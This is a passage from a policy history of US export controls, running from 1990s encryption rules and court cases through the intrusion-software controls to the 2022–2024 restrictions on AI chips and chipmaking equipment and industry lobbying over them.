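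The companies' allies in Congress went further. The Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act and the Senate's PROTECT Act would have ended the technical review before export and the reporting afterwards, according to Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre. Committees approved versions of both bills in 1999, but neither advanced beyond that stage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

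Hoffman and colleagues, partly funded by the industry lobbying group Americans for Computer Privacy, supplied the industry's best numbers that June. They found 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain led with 139, and Germany had 104. At least 167 products used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard. The products the researchers tested were on average about as good as American ones. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that gave 128-bit protection to users of export browsers limited to 40 bits.

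These counts show that foreign buyers had alternatives but give little indication of how many chose them, because the researchers counted products rather than sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) found that American software still dominated world markets, and that customers sometimes preferred foreign products because they could not judge how strong the encryption was.

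The clearest example of American companies losing a market involved Brokat, a German company that sold online banking software. German banks could not get encryption as strong as Brokat's in American browsers, and the advisory subcommittee credited Brokat with half of Europe's internet banking market. The subcommittee wrote that for many business customers, encryption "is a checklist item, and its absence is a deal breaker." Encryption brought in a tenth or less of Brokat's revenue, so American companies lost a chance at a much larger business because of a control on one feature.

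### Bernstein and Junger

Two professors sued over the export rules while companies lobbied. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, partly as a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn a message into a short fixed-length code, and Snuffle turned any suitable hash function into an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the program, his instructions for it and his academic paper. It withdrew its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued.

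In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs, so a license requirement restrained speech before publication. Such a restraint needs strict safeguards, and the licensing rules had almost none. Officials could refuse any license they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once an application reached the president, and applicants could not go to court.

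The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, regardless of the ideas it contained. The majority answered that people read source code, that a computer cannot run it until it is translated into object code, and that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a function. The dissenting judge thought that exporting source code was usually conduct rather than expression. The majority expressed no opinion on object code. This omission is relevant to the later dispute over whether model weights are speech. The court vacated the ruling before it had much practical effect.

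Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code but might need a license to export it electronically. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* (2000) celebrated the ruling. The court sent the case back to the trial court to consider under the new export rule. The two cases left no binding appeals court decision striking down an encryption control.

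### Why the government changed its mind

At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), a reporter asked whether corporate pressure was behind the change. Hamre said it was not, and that the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new strategy.

That denial would be weak evidence on its own, but the department had a plausible motive. Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999), in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, reported that 95 percent of the department's communications went over public circuits or used commercial hardware and software. The department therefore needed American companies to put strong security into ordinary products. The 1996 government study had already suggested that export controls discouraged them from doing so.

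Other officials described a larger role for industry. Steinberg said the administration had worked with Americans for Computer Privacy and another industry group, the Computer Systems Policy Project. Attorney General Janet Reno, who had warned Congress about criminals' use of encryption only that July, said companies had suggested a technical center to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence. The companies had offered this help in return for looser controls.

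McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the bills in Congress explained the reversal, since senators could block them and Clinton had threatened a veto. He also doubted that Gore had acted to help his presidential campaign, because technology executives cared more about internet taxes and lawsuits over the Y2K bug. He pointed instead to a bill that the administration proposed alongside the new rule, which would have let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they had obtained it. If the security agencies accepted the new rule in exchange for this bill, they made a poor trade, because Congress never passed it. The Indian technology site CIOL thought industry lobbying was starting to hurt the Democrats' chances in the 2000 election.

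The court cases explain the source code provision better than they explain the rest of the rule. Bernstein had won on published source code eight months before the bureau freed it, but his win did not cover the compiled programs that companies sold, which the rule also freed. The bureau said the source code provision was partly meant to take account of open-source software development.

Electronic commerce is the most convincing general explanation. Gore's 1998 announcement favored banks and online merchants, and the 1999 strategy was based on the premise that internet trade needed strong encryption everywhere. Foreign products made the old limits less useful and more expensive, but their number had grown steadily for years, so they do not explain the timing. The Defense Department had come to want the change, and lobbyists probably sped it up and influenced its details.

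The rules for exports to Europe offer better evidence of influence. In the January 2000 rule, the bureau noted that several companies feared the European Union would let its exporters ship encryption freely within Europe and to certain other countries. It promised not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage. The EU adopted such a policy that June, and in July the White House announced that American exporters could ship to EU members and eight other countries without the 30-day wait or the separate rules for governments.

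### What the security agencies kept

The agencies still reviewed most products, received reports on many exports and required licenses for many sales to foreign governments. When a reporter asked why government sales still needed licenses, Hamre replied, "Because we insisted on it." The rule also kept the existing restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

The reviews gave the agencies technical information as well as a chance to object. Companies had to describe their encryption methods and key lengths and send a copy of each request to an office at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Hamre said the reports would help the government understand what encryption was in use abroad and develop tools to deal with it.

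Exporters complained about the paperwork. IBM, commenting on the rule published in the Federal Register (2000), praised it as a breakthrough but counted 12 product groups that still had separate rules. The bureau had estimated that a company would need four hours to prepare each half-yearly report, while IBM expected to need more than 1,000. IBM also asked for the right to sell every product to every customer outside the embargoed countries after one review. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) further reduced the review and reporting requirements but did not abolish them.

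### FREAK and Logjam

Old limits can stay in software long after the law changes. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s the designers of the standard protocol for this included "export" methods so that American products could work abroad. These encrypted messages with 40-bit keys and, in many cases, used 512-bit public keys to agree on a shared secret. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys because mathematicians know shortcuts for breaking them. Most companies no longer needed the export methods from 2000, but many website operators left them switched on.

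In March 2015 researchers from the French computing institute INRIA, Microsoft and other organizations disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The website would reply with a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could break that key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing, then read or change the traffic. Many websites reused their 512-bit key, so breaking it once could expose many visitors. About a third of secure websites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's, were vulnerable.

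Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a secret. This time the fault was in the protocol, so browsers without FREAK's bug were vulnerable too. After about a week of heavy calculation on a 512-bit prime number, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Most vulnerable websites shared the same few primes. About 8 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

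The old methods existed only because of the export rules, though browser makers and website operators deserve some of the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove them. The attacks worked as well against Americans as against the foreigners whose encryption the government had wanted to weaken. Browser makers fixed the flaws by rejecting short public keys and dropping the export methods.

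## Intrusion software and the first control on AI software, 2013 to 2021

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added hacking tools to their control list. The wording also covered security companies, which test their customers' defenses with the same techniques that attackers use. The new control had looked easier to defend than the one on encryption, because encryption mostly protects computers and hacking tools break into them.

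### What the 2013 wording covered

The control was aimed at commercial spyware. In testimony to Congress, Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, named Hacking Team of Italy, Gamma/FinFisher of Germany and Vupen of France as the kind of company members had in mind (Wolf, 2016, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*).

The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid detection by security tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make the device run instructions from outside. They controlled the equipment and programs used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the "technology", or technical know-how, for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled because otherwise anyone with an infected computer could have become an exporter by forwarding an email.

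Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks and report the weaknesses, need programs that do all of this. The technology entry reached further. If a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and emails the company an explanation of how an attacker could take the router over, she has sent abroad the know-how for developing intrusion software and might need a license. Showing the explanation first to a colleague who is in Texas on a work visa would be a deemed export, because American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the country.

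### The proposal of May 2015

BIS usually adopts Wassenaar changes as final rules, but while drafting this one its officials worried that the technology entry could harm American cyber defense, so they published a proposal and asked for comments. The proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a license for every destination except Canada and allowed almost no license exceptions. It would have set a presumption of denial for products that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. It would also have let BIS demand source code from applicants.

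BIS knew that the rule would cover more than spyware. The proposal listed penetration testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities among the controlled items, and BIS expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licenses. But it said it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and it asked companies whether the rule would hurt legitimate research.

BIS had received 264 comments by the July deadline, and Wolf described "virtually all of them" as negative. Cisco argued that it needed attackers' techniques to test its own products. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, joined smaller ones in a new Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek, Google asked for a simple flowchart showing who needed a license, and it wanted the Wassenaar members to fix the control that December.

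The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal* excerpts comments that disagreed about what should replace the proposal. Rapid7, which makes the penetration testing tool Metasploit, wanted BIS to exempt products with safety features "like those in Metasploit", which would have favored Rapid7 over competitors whose products lacked such features. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups supported controls on surveillance exports but doubted that any purely technical definition could separate those exports from research. Chris Soghoian, a technologist at the ACLU writing in a personal capacity, wanted BIS to go further and control exploits marketed to governments for surveillance.

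The most persuasive comments described specific harms. Tom Cross, of the security company Drawbridge Networks, pointed out that BIS would exempt information only if its author was preparing to publish it. Researchers often give software makers information that they never publish because criminals could use it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation described a student at a British university whose ethics board had censored his dissertation for fear of the Wassenaar entries, although the foundation thought the entries did not require this. BIS published answers to 32 frequently asked questions. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied that the answers had not made the proposal narrower or clearer.

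### Back to Wassenaar

BIS gave up the proposal in stages. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* dates the withdrawal to late July 2015, but in January 2016 Wolf told Congress only that BIS would not adopt the rule as proposed and had not decided what to do instead. By then more than a hundred members of Congress had written to the national security adviser, Susan Rice, asking her to stop the rule, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. The Information Technology Industry Council and 11 other trade associations asked the administration to renegotiate the control itself. WTTL (2016), a trade newsletter, listed the American Petroleum Institute among them, which suggests that buyers of security services were worried as well as sellers.

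On March 1, 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker replied that the United States had proposed eliminating the controls on technology for developing intrusion software. The other members did not agree in 2016, but in December 2017 they accepted narrower changes. According to CyberScoop, Katie Moussouris, an independent security researcher, had helped write these changes as a technical expert. The changes kept the technology on the control list but exempted the exchange of information to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.

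Other governments had less trouble with the original wording. In State Department testimony, Van Diepen (2016) conceded that the American proposal had "missed the mark" but reported that most Wassenaar members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". The difference was partly due to Washington's choices. Wassenaar had put the entries on the least sensitive part of its list, which left each government room to be lenient, and four members of Congress noted that EU countries had not applied a deemed export rule to intrusion software. Lax enforcement probably also explains some of the lack of controversy. BSA (2017), the software industry's trade association, complained that countries were applying the control inconsistently and that in some it was not preventing the sales it was meant to stop.

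### The rule of October 2021

BIS adopted the renegotiated control in *Information Security Controls* (2021), an interim final rule that took effect in March 2022 after a delay. BIS kept the definition of intrusion software, which many commenters had criticized, but changed the entries based on it and created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports).

| | Proposal of May 2015 | Rule of October 2021 |
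|---|---|---|
| Controlled programs are those designed for | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| Programs that only install authorized updates | No exemption | Exempt |
| Sharing know-how to fix a flaw or respond to an attack | No exemption | Exempt |
| Destinations that need no license | Canada | Canada, and most others under ACE |
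| Rootkits and zero-day exploits | Presumption of denial | No special presumption |

The change in the first row matters because a program that cleans an infected computer has to communicate with the malware on it. "Command and control" describes an attacker directing the malware remotely. BIS wrote that the phrase addressed cybersecurity companies' concerns.

ACE sorts buyers by country and type. An American company can sell a controlled testing tool to a bank in Shanghai without a license, because banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies get favorable treatment. It needs a license to sell the same tool to the Shanghai police or to an ordinary software company there. ACE does not cover sales to embargoed countries, or any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

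The evidence that companies influenced this rule is strong. They made specific, dated requests, the text changed to match several of them, and BIS cited their comments as its reason for returning to Wassenaar. But BIS had doubts before the first comment arrived, and government agencies that managed cybersecurity also objected. The companies seem to have supplied details and political pressure for a correction that some officials already suspected was necessary.

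### Correcting an error or narrowing a control

One way to tell a correction from a concession is to check whether the products officials meant to control still need a license afterwards. The exemptions for fixing flaws and installing updates are corrections by this test. A company selling spyware like Hacking Team's would still need a license, even to sell to a friendly country's police, if it knew they would use it on phones without the owners' permission.

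Other changes did weaken the proposal against its intended targets. BIS dropped the presumption of denial for zero-day exploits, which spyware makers value highly. It also extended ACE to systems for large-scale interception and analysis of internet traffic. These systems had drawn far fewer comments than the rest of the proposal, so lobbying is a weaker explanation for that change than for the others.

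BIS responded similarly to the next round of comments. It received only 12, and in its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), it accepted requests to define government buyers more precisely and to reword a paragraph of double negatives. It refused to drop the license requirement for people acting on behalf of governments in countries of concern, although one company said the requirement would discourage work with foreign researchers. It also refused to widen the exemption for sharing information about flaws. One commenter called BIS's estimate of the yearly paperwork cost, $2,520, far too low, but nobody submitted a better figure. BIS also closed a loophole that would have let exporters add encryption to a hacking tool and ship it under the more generous encryption exception.

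### The European Union's recast of 2021

The European Union had applied the 2013 Wassenaar entries since the end of 2014. The larger dispute within the EU was over surveillance technology that Wassenaar did not list. In September 2016 the European Commission proposed that the EU create its own list, starting with monitoring centers, where police view intercepted communications, and systems that store communications data. The Commission also wanted to require licenses for unlisted products that might be used in serious human rights violations.

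Industry associations, including DigitalEurope and Germany's BDI, opposed a list that applied only in Europe because competitors elsewhere could sell the same products freely. They also argued that exporters could not judge how a foreign government would treat its citizens. Amnesty International, Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and other groups wanted the EU list, a duty on companies to investigate human rights risks, and public reporting of licenses. Many of these groups did not want tighter controls in general, and Privacy International (2017) and its co-signers urged the Wassenaar members to remove encryption from their list altogether.

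In January 2018 the European Parliament backed a stronger text by 571 votes to 29. The member states were divided, and several, including Sweden and Finland, opposed an EU-only list. The final regulation, in force since September 2021, has no such list. An exporter of unlisted surveillance technology needs a license if its government tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a license. Governments can extend this duty to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

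The industry associations thus avoided the EU list and most of the legal responsibility for predicting abuse. The human rights groups got a license requirement based on human rights, which the industry had resisted, and yearly figures on surveillance licenses. Dropping the list narrowed the controls rather than correcting a mistake, since the Commission had specifically meant to cover monitoring centers. It is hard to say how much of this narrowing companies achieved, because governments that wanted to protect their exporters, or preferred to act through Wassenaar, had the same aim.

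### AI enters American controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November, BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) sought public comment on how to do this and listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category had 11 examples, including neural networks, machine translation, speech recognition, game playing, cloud services and AI chips. A control on all of these would have covered much of the software industry.

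BIS was only asking for public comments, though, and the list gave examples of areas where it might look for technology to control. It also promised not to extend its authority over fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish. After members of the public asked for more time, BIS moved the comment deadline from December 19, 2018, to January 10, 2019.

BIS received more than 200 comments. Technology companies and their associations asked for narrow technical definitions and for controls that other countries would share, and they warned that AI research was already too international for the United States to contain alone. University associations asked BIS to protect the fundamental research exemption, which it had already promised to do. They still had reason to ask, because a deemed export control on machine learning could have required licenses for foreign students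 and staff working on research that a company wanted to keep private.

The first control on AI software followed in January 2020. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to recognizing images, to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures or in three-dimensional maps made of points. For example, an intelligence analyst looking for missile launchers might mark examples of launchers and of other objects in some pictures. The program would adjust the launcher images to a common size, color and orientation, train the network on both kinds of example, and use it to look for launchers in new pictures.

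A program needed a license only if it did all of this and had a graphical interface for marking the objects. The control did not cover a program that took typed commands, or a trained network sold without the program that had trained it. BIS did not try to control the weights of a trained model until 2025. Programs that were covered needed a license for export to any country except Canada, unless they were going to the U.S. government. The listing would lapse after a year unless BIS renewed it, which it did in January 2021, and the United States planned to propose the control to Wassenaar.

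BIS never proposed to control all 11 examples from 2018, so the fact that it controlled only one kind of program in 2020 does not show that lobbying succeeded. In a note to clients, *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export Including to Foreign National Employees*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini thought the control was probably a response to the 2018 Act and notice. But BIS used a separate procedure, dating from 2012, for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, and it did not cite the comments as a reason for the rule's scope. The rule's four conditions are so specific that officials may have had a particular product in mind. BIS may have made the rule narrow because companies asked for narrow definitions, or because it wanted to control one tool quickly and leave the rest of AI for later.

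## American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, 2018 to 2024

The satellite image labeling software that BIS controlled in 2020 was a minor product. AI chips and the machines that make them were a far larger business, and China was one of its biggest markets. Between 2019 and 2024, American officials moved from restricting two Chinese companies to restricting what the whole country could buy.

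### Huawei and SMIC

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Suppliers needed a license to sell Huawei American goods, but the listing did not cover many foreign-made chips with little American content. Micron, an American memory chip maker, resumed some shipments within weeks. In May 2020 the department used a foreign direct product rule to extend the license requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so the department extended the rule to those in August.

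In December 2020 BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometers, with smaller figures for newer technology. BIS set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, and it reviewed other applications case by case. Many machines work for several generations, so suppliers could still hope to sell SMIC equipment that was also useful for advanced chips.

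In July 2022 Lam Research and KLA, two American equipment makers, disclosed that the government had moved the limit from 10 nanometers to 14, according to Asia Times. The next month BIS sent is-informed letters to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and its rival AMD, requiring licenses to export their best chips to China. The public learned of these private instructions because the companies told their investors.

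### The rule of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, officials replaced the letters with general rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send China chips above a performance threshold, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking machines. Exporters also needed a license to send almost any American item to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips, such as processors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. American citizens and residents needed a license to help such a factory, even with foreign goods, which stopped many engineers from servicing machines there. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS wrote another foreign direct product rule to cover them.

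BIS presumed denial for most license applications but promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. It expected 1,700 more applications a year.

The government argued that China used advanced computing to plan military operations, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. Chinese policy deliberately shared civilian technology with the military, so BIS argued that exporters could not reliably tell which sales were harmless. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had also announced that the United States would now seek "as large a lead as possible" over its rivals, where it had once tried to stay a couple of generations ahead.

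Companies complained that they had no chance to comment beforehand and little time to prepare. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, and that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and components.

### Designing a chip to fit the rule

Under the 2022 threshold, a chip needed a license only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored 4,800 or more for processing speed. BIS calculated the score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication makes speeds at different number lengths comparable. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

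Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and therefore needed a license. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, which calculated just as fast. Nvidia had slowed its connection to 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no license. Nvidia later sold China the H800, a version of its newer H100 that also had a slower connection.

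The slower connection was a handicap because companies train large models on many chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can arrange the work to reduce that traffic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Nvidia redesigned these chips to fit the existing rule, so it could sell them without having to persuade any official to change it. The maker of the fictional Orrin did the same with its 11-nanometer version. A redesign is easier to document than lobbying, since anyone can compare a chip's specifications with the published threshold. It is also less secure, because officials can move the threshold after the company has paid for the redesign.

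BIS revised its chip limits in October 2023 after concluding that some chips below the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it controlled. It dropped the connection speed condition, citing public comments among its reasons (BIS), and defined the processing score more precisely as total processing performance (TPP). A data center chip now needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

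Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing technology. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips instead. Suppose a company replaced one A100 with three chips, each a third of its size and with a TPP of 1,664. Each chip's TPP would be well below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, so it would need a license.

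Weaker data center chips fell into a middle band. Exporters could ship them under a new license exception if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. The band covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | License needed for China, 2022 rule | License needed for China, 2023 rule |
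|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit beneath the middle band. Its TPP of 2,368 was below the 2,400 limit and its density of 2.9 was below 3.2, so exporters did not even have to notify BIS. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. A computer running a trained model often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was much better suited to running models than to training them. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds limited memory speed.

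In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies against designing around the limits. If a redesigned chip let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the government did not require licenses for Nvidia's redesigned H20 until April 2025. Nvidia's annual reports show that revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $10.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $17.1 billion in the next, though China's share of the total fell from 17 to 13 percent. Redesigning its chips had kept Nvidia's sales to China growing, but those sales depended on officials leaving the limits unchanged.

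Nvidia also argued against tighter limits. In June 2023 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that a ban on selling data center chips to China would cause American companies to lose opportunities there permanently. BIS tightened the limits four months later.

### What the comments changed

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. Commenters complained that the rule did not define an "operation", so two engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip. BIS agreed and developed the total processing performance (TPP) method with one of its advisory committees, so industry experts helped write the measure that BIS used to tighten the limits.

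Companies mostly succeeded when they asked for clarity. The rules had referred vaguely to any other item as powerful as a controlled chip, and BIS replaced that reference with specific additions to nine categories. It specified which activities by American staff needed a license and exempted administrative and clerical work. It also corrected an error that would have required licenses to send some computer technology to every country except Canada.

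Requests to relax the policy were less successful. BIS refused to let companies use license exceptions for parts going to restricted factories and supercomputers, even to support items that China had received legally before October 2022. It also rejected the argument that companies' own compliance programs made further controls unnecessary. Shapiro found the same pattern in other federal rulemaking.

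BIS also extended the chip license requirement to dozens more countries because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to obtain chips. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more types of chipmaking equipment to the control list.

### The equipment makers' request for equal treatment

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American equipment makers, could not respond to the controls by offering slower products, as Nvidia had. Selling almost any American item to an advanced Chinese factory required a license, whatever the item's specifications. The companies mainly asked for foreign competitors to face the same restrictions.

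The three companies' combined revenue from China was about $15.6 billion, nearly a third of their total, according to figures in Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022). The research firm estimated that the new controls would cost them between $1.4 billion and $5 billion of that revenue.

The industry had long argued that controls by one country would fail. SEMI, the equipment makers' association, had written in comments on BIS's search for "foundational" technologies under the 2018 Act that most chip technology was widely available abroad. On the day BIS released the 2022 rule, the chipmakers' association asked the government to work with other countries to "help level the playing field" (Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022)). The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) objected to "novel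 and complex unilateral" controls. The association represented nearly two-thirds of the chip industry outside the United States, which may explain why it asked for cooperation with allies rather than penalties for foreign companies.

The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* said that foreign competitors had increased their exports to China while American companies waited for licenses or tried to work out whether they needed them.

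Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, Democrats from California, where all three equipment makers have their headquarters, took up the complaint in August 2024. Lofgren and Padilla (2024) wrote that before 2022 Lam had a global monopoly on certain etching machines for memory chips. After American rules forced Lam out of the factory of YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, which also supplied YMTC, quickly developed a similar machine to replace Lam's. If that account is right, the American rules deprived Lam of a customer, slowed YMTC only briefly and gave a foreign rival a reason to improve its technology.

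The letter also cited ASML, whose revenue from China rose 161 percent between 2022 and 2023. This is weaker evidence of unfair competition, because ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which no American company offers for large-scale production. Most of its extra sales were therefore not orders that Applied or Lam had lost. The increase does support the separate point that Chinese factories could still get important equipment from an allied country.

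The argument that foreign suppliers will fill the gap left by American controls can justify either loosening those controls or extending them to foreign suppliers. BIS acknowledged that controls imposed by one country alone created an uneven playing field, and it had its own concerns about Chinese factories. The Biden administration chose to press its allies. Japan and the Netherlands adopted new equipment controls in 2023, but Washington wanted more. Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, reported that Washington wanted the Dutch to stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese companies already owned, and that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, was about to visit the Netherlands. Washington had also asked Japan to expand its equipment controls and was pressing South Korea to do the same.

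American companies probably did not create the policy of seeking allied controls, since officials already needed allied cooperation to make the American controls work. But the companies gave officials examples of what happened without that cooperation, and their objection to American controls became an argument for foreign ones.

### The rule of December 2024

American officials also considered applying their own rules directly to Tokyo Electron and ASML. They raised this during months of talks with Tokyo and The Hague but did not do it, according to The Columbian. In July 2024, two sources had told Reuters that the planned rule would exempt shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea (Free Malaysia Today's *US exempts allies from new China chip equipment export rule* (2024)).

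BIS released the rule on December 2. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts eight major actions in the package. One was a control on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor at high speed. The control applied to memory sold separately, so it did not stop sales of the H20, which had such memory built in.

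BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. Officials had found that restricted Chinese companies kept buying machines made abroad with American technology, or containing chips made with it. BIS told exporters to presume that every chip was made using at least one American machine. A single ordinary chip in a Korean-made machine could therefore bring the machine under American rules.

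BIS then exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, from most of these requirements (CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024)). It did not exempt South Korea, despite the July report. BIS said the exempt governments belonged to multilateral export control groups and had the authority to control important equipment themselves. That does not fully explain the list, because South Korea also belongs to one of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

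Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains this better. South Korea and Singapore made equipment and had not matched American controls, so they would face the rules until they did. Germany had also resisted but got an exemption, which Rhodium thought Washington might revoke. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo from a consulting firm, said Japan and the Netherlands got exemptions in exchange for new controls that they would announce. The threat of American jurisdiction gave both governments a reason to adopt controls, and the exemption let them decide how to license their own companies.

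American equipment makers got only part of what they wanted. Washington pushed foreign governments to tighten their controls but did not bind the largest foreign competitors to American rules. It also treated American companies worse in one respect. If an American company and a Japanese company both make machines in Malaysia for a blacklisted Chinese chip factory, the American company needs a license for a long list of equipment, while the Japanese company needs one for only a single category on that list. Shares in Applied, Lam and KLA still rose on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors had feared stricter rules. ASML expected no material effect on its 2024 results.

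The December rule drew 13 comments, according to BIS. One of them, the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on December 5 and January 16 Export Control Rules*, repeated the argument that sales in China paid for advanced work and jobs in the United States.

### Lost revenue

Companies predicted that controls would reduce their revenue and therefore their research. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), American chip companies made 75 percent of their sales overseas, and those sales funded the research that kept them ahead. That figure covers every foreign market, so it gives little idea of how much revenue they would lose if they lost part of the Chinese market.

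Equipment makers' total sales to China at first moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. The last column below comes from the companies' annual reports, and the others from Rhodium Group's data.

| Company | China revenue before the 2022 rule | Estimated loss from the rule | China's share of revenue before the rule | China's share, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.5 billion | $0.7–2.4 billion | 33% | 37% |
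| Lam Research | $5.4 billion | $0.5–1.7 billion | 31% | 42% |
| KLA | $2.7 billion | $0.2–0.9 billion | 29% | 43% |

The three companies together had revenue of more than $20 billion from China in fiscal 2024. Chinese chipmakers were building factories for older types of chips, which the rules largely did not restrict, and buying equipment early in case the rules tightened. Weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share of the companies' sales. The companies may still have sold less than they would have without controls, but their Chinese business did not shrink in those years.

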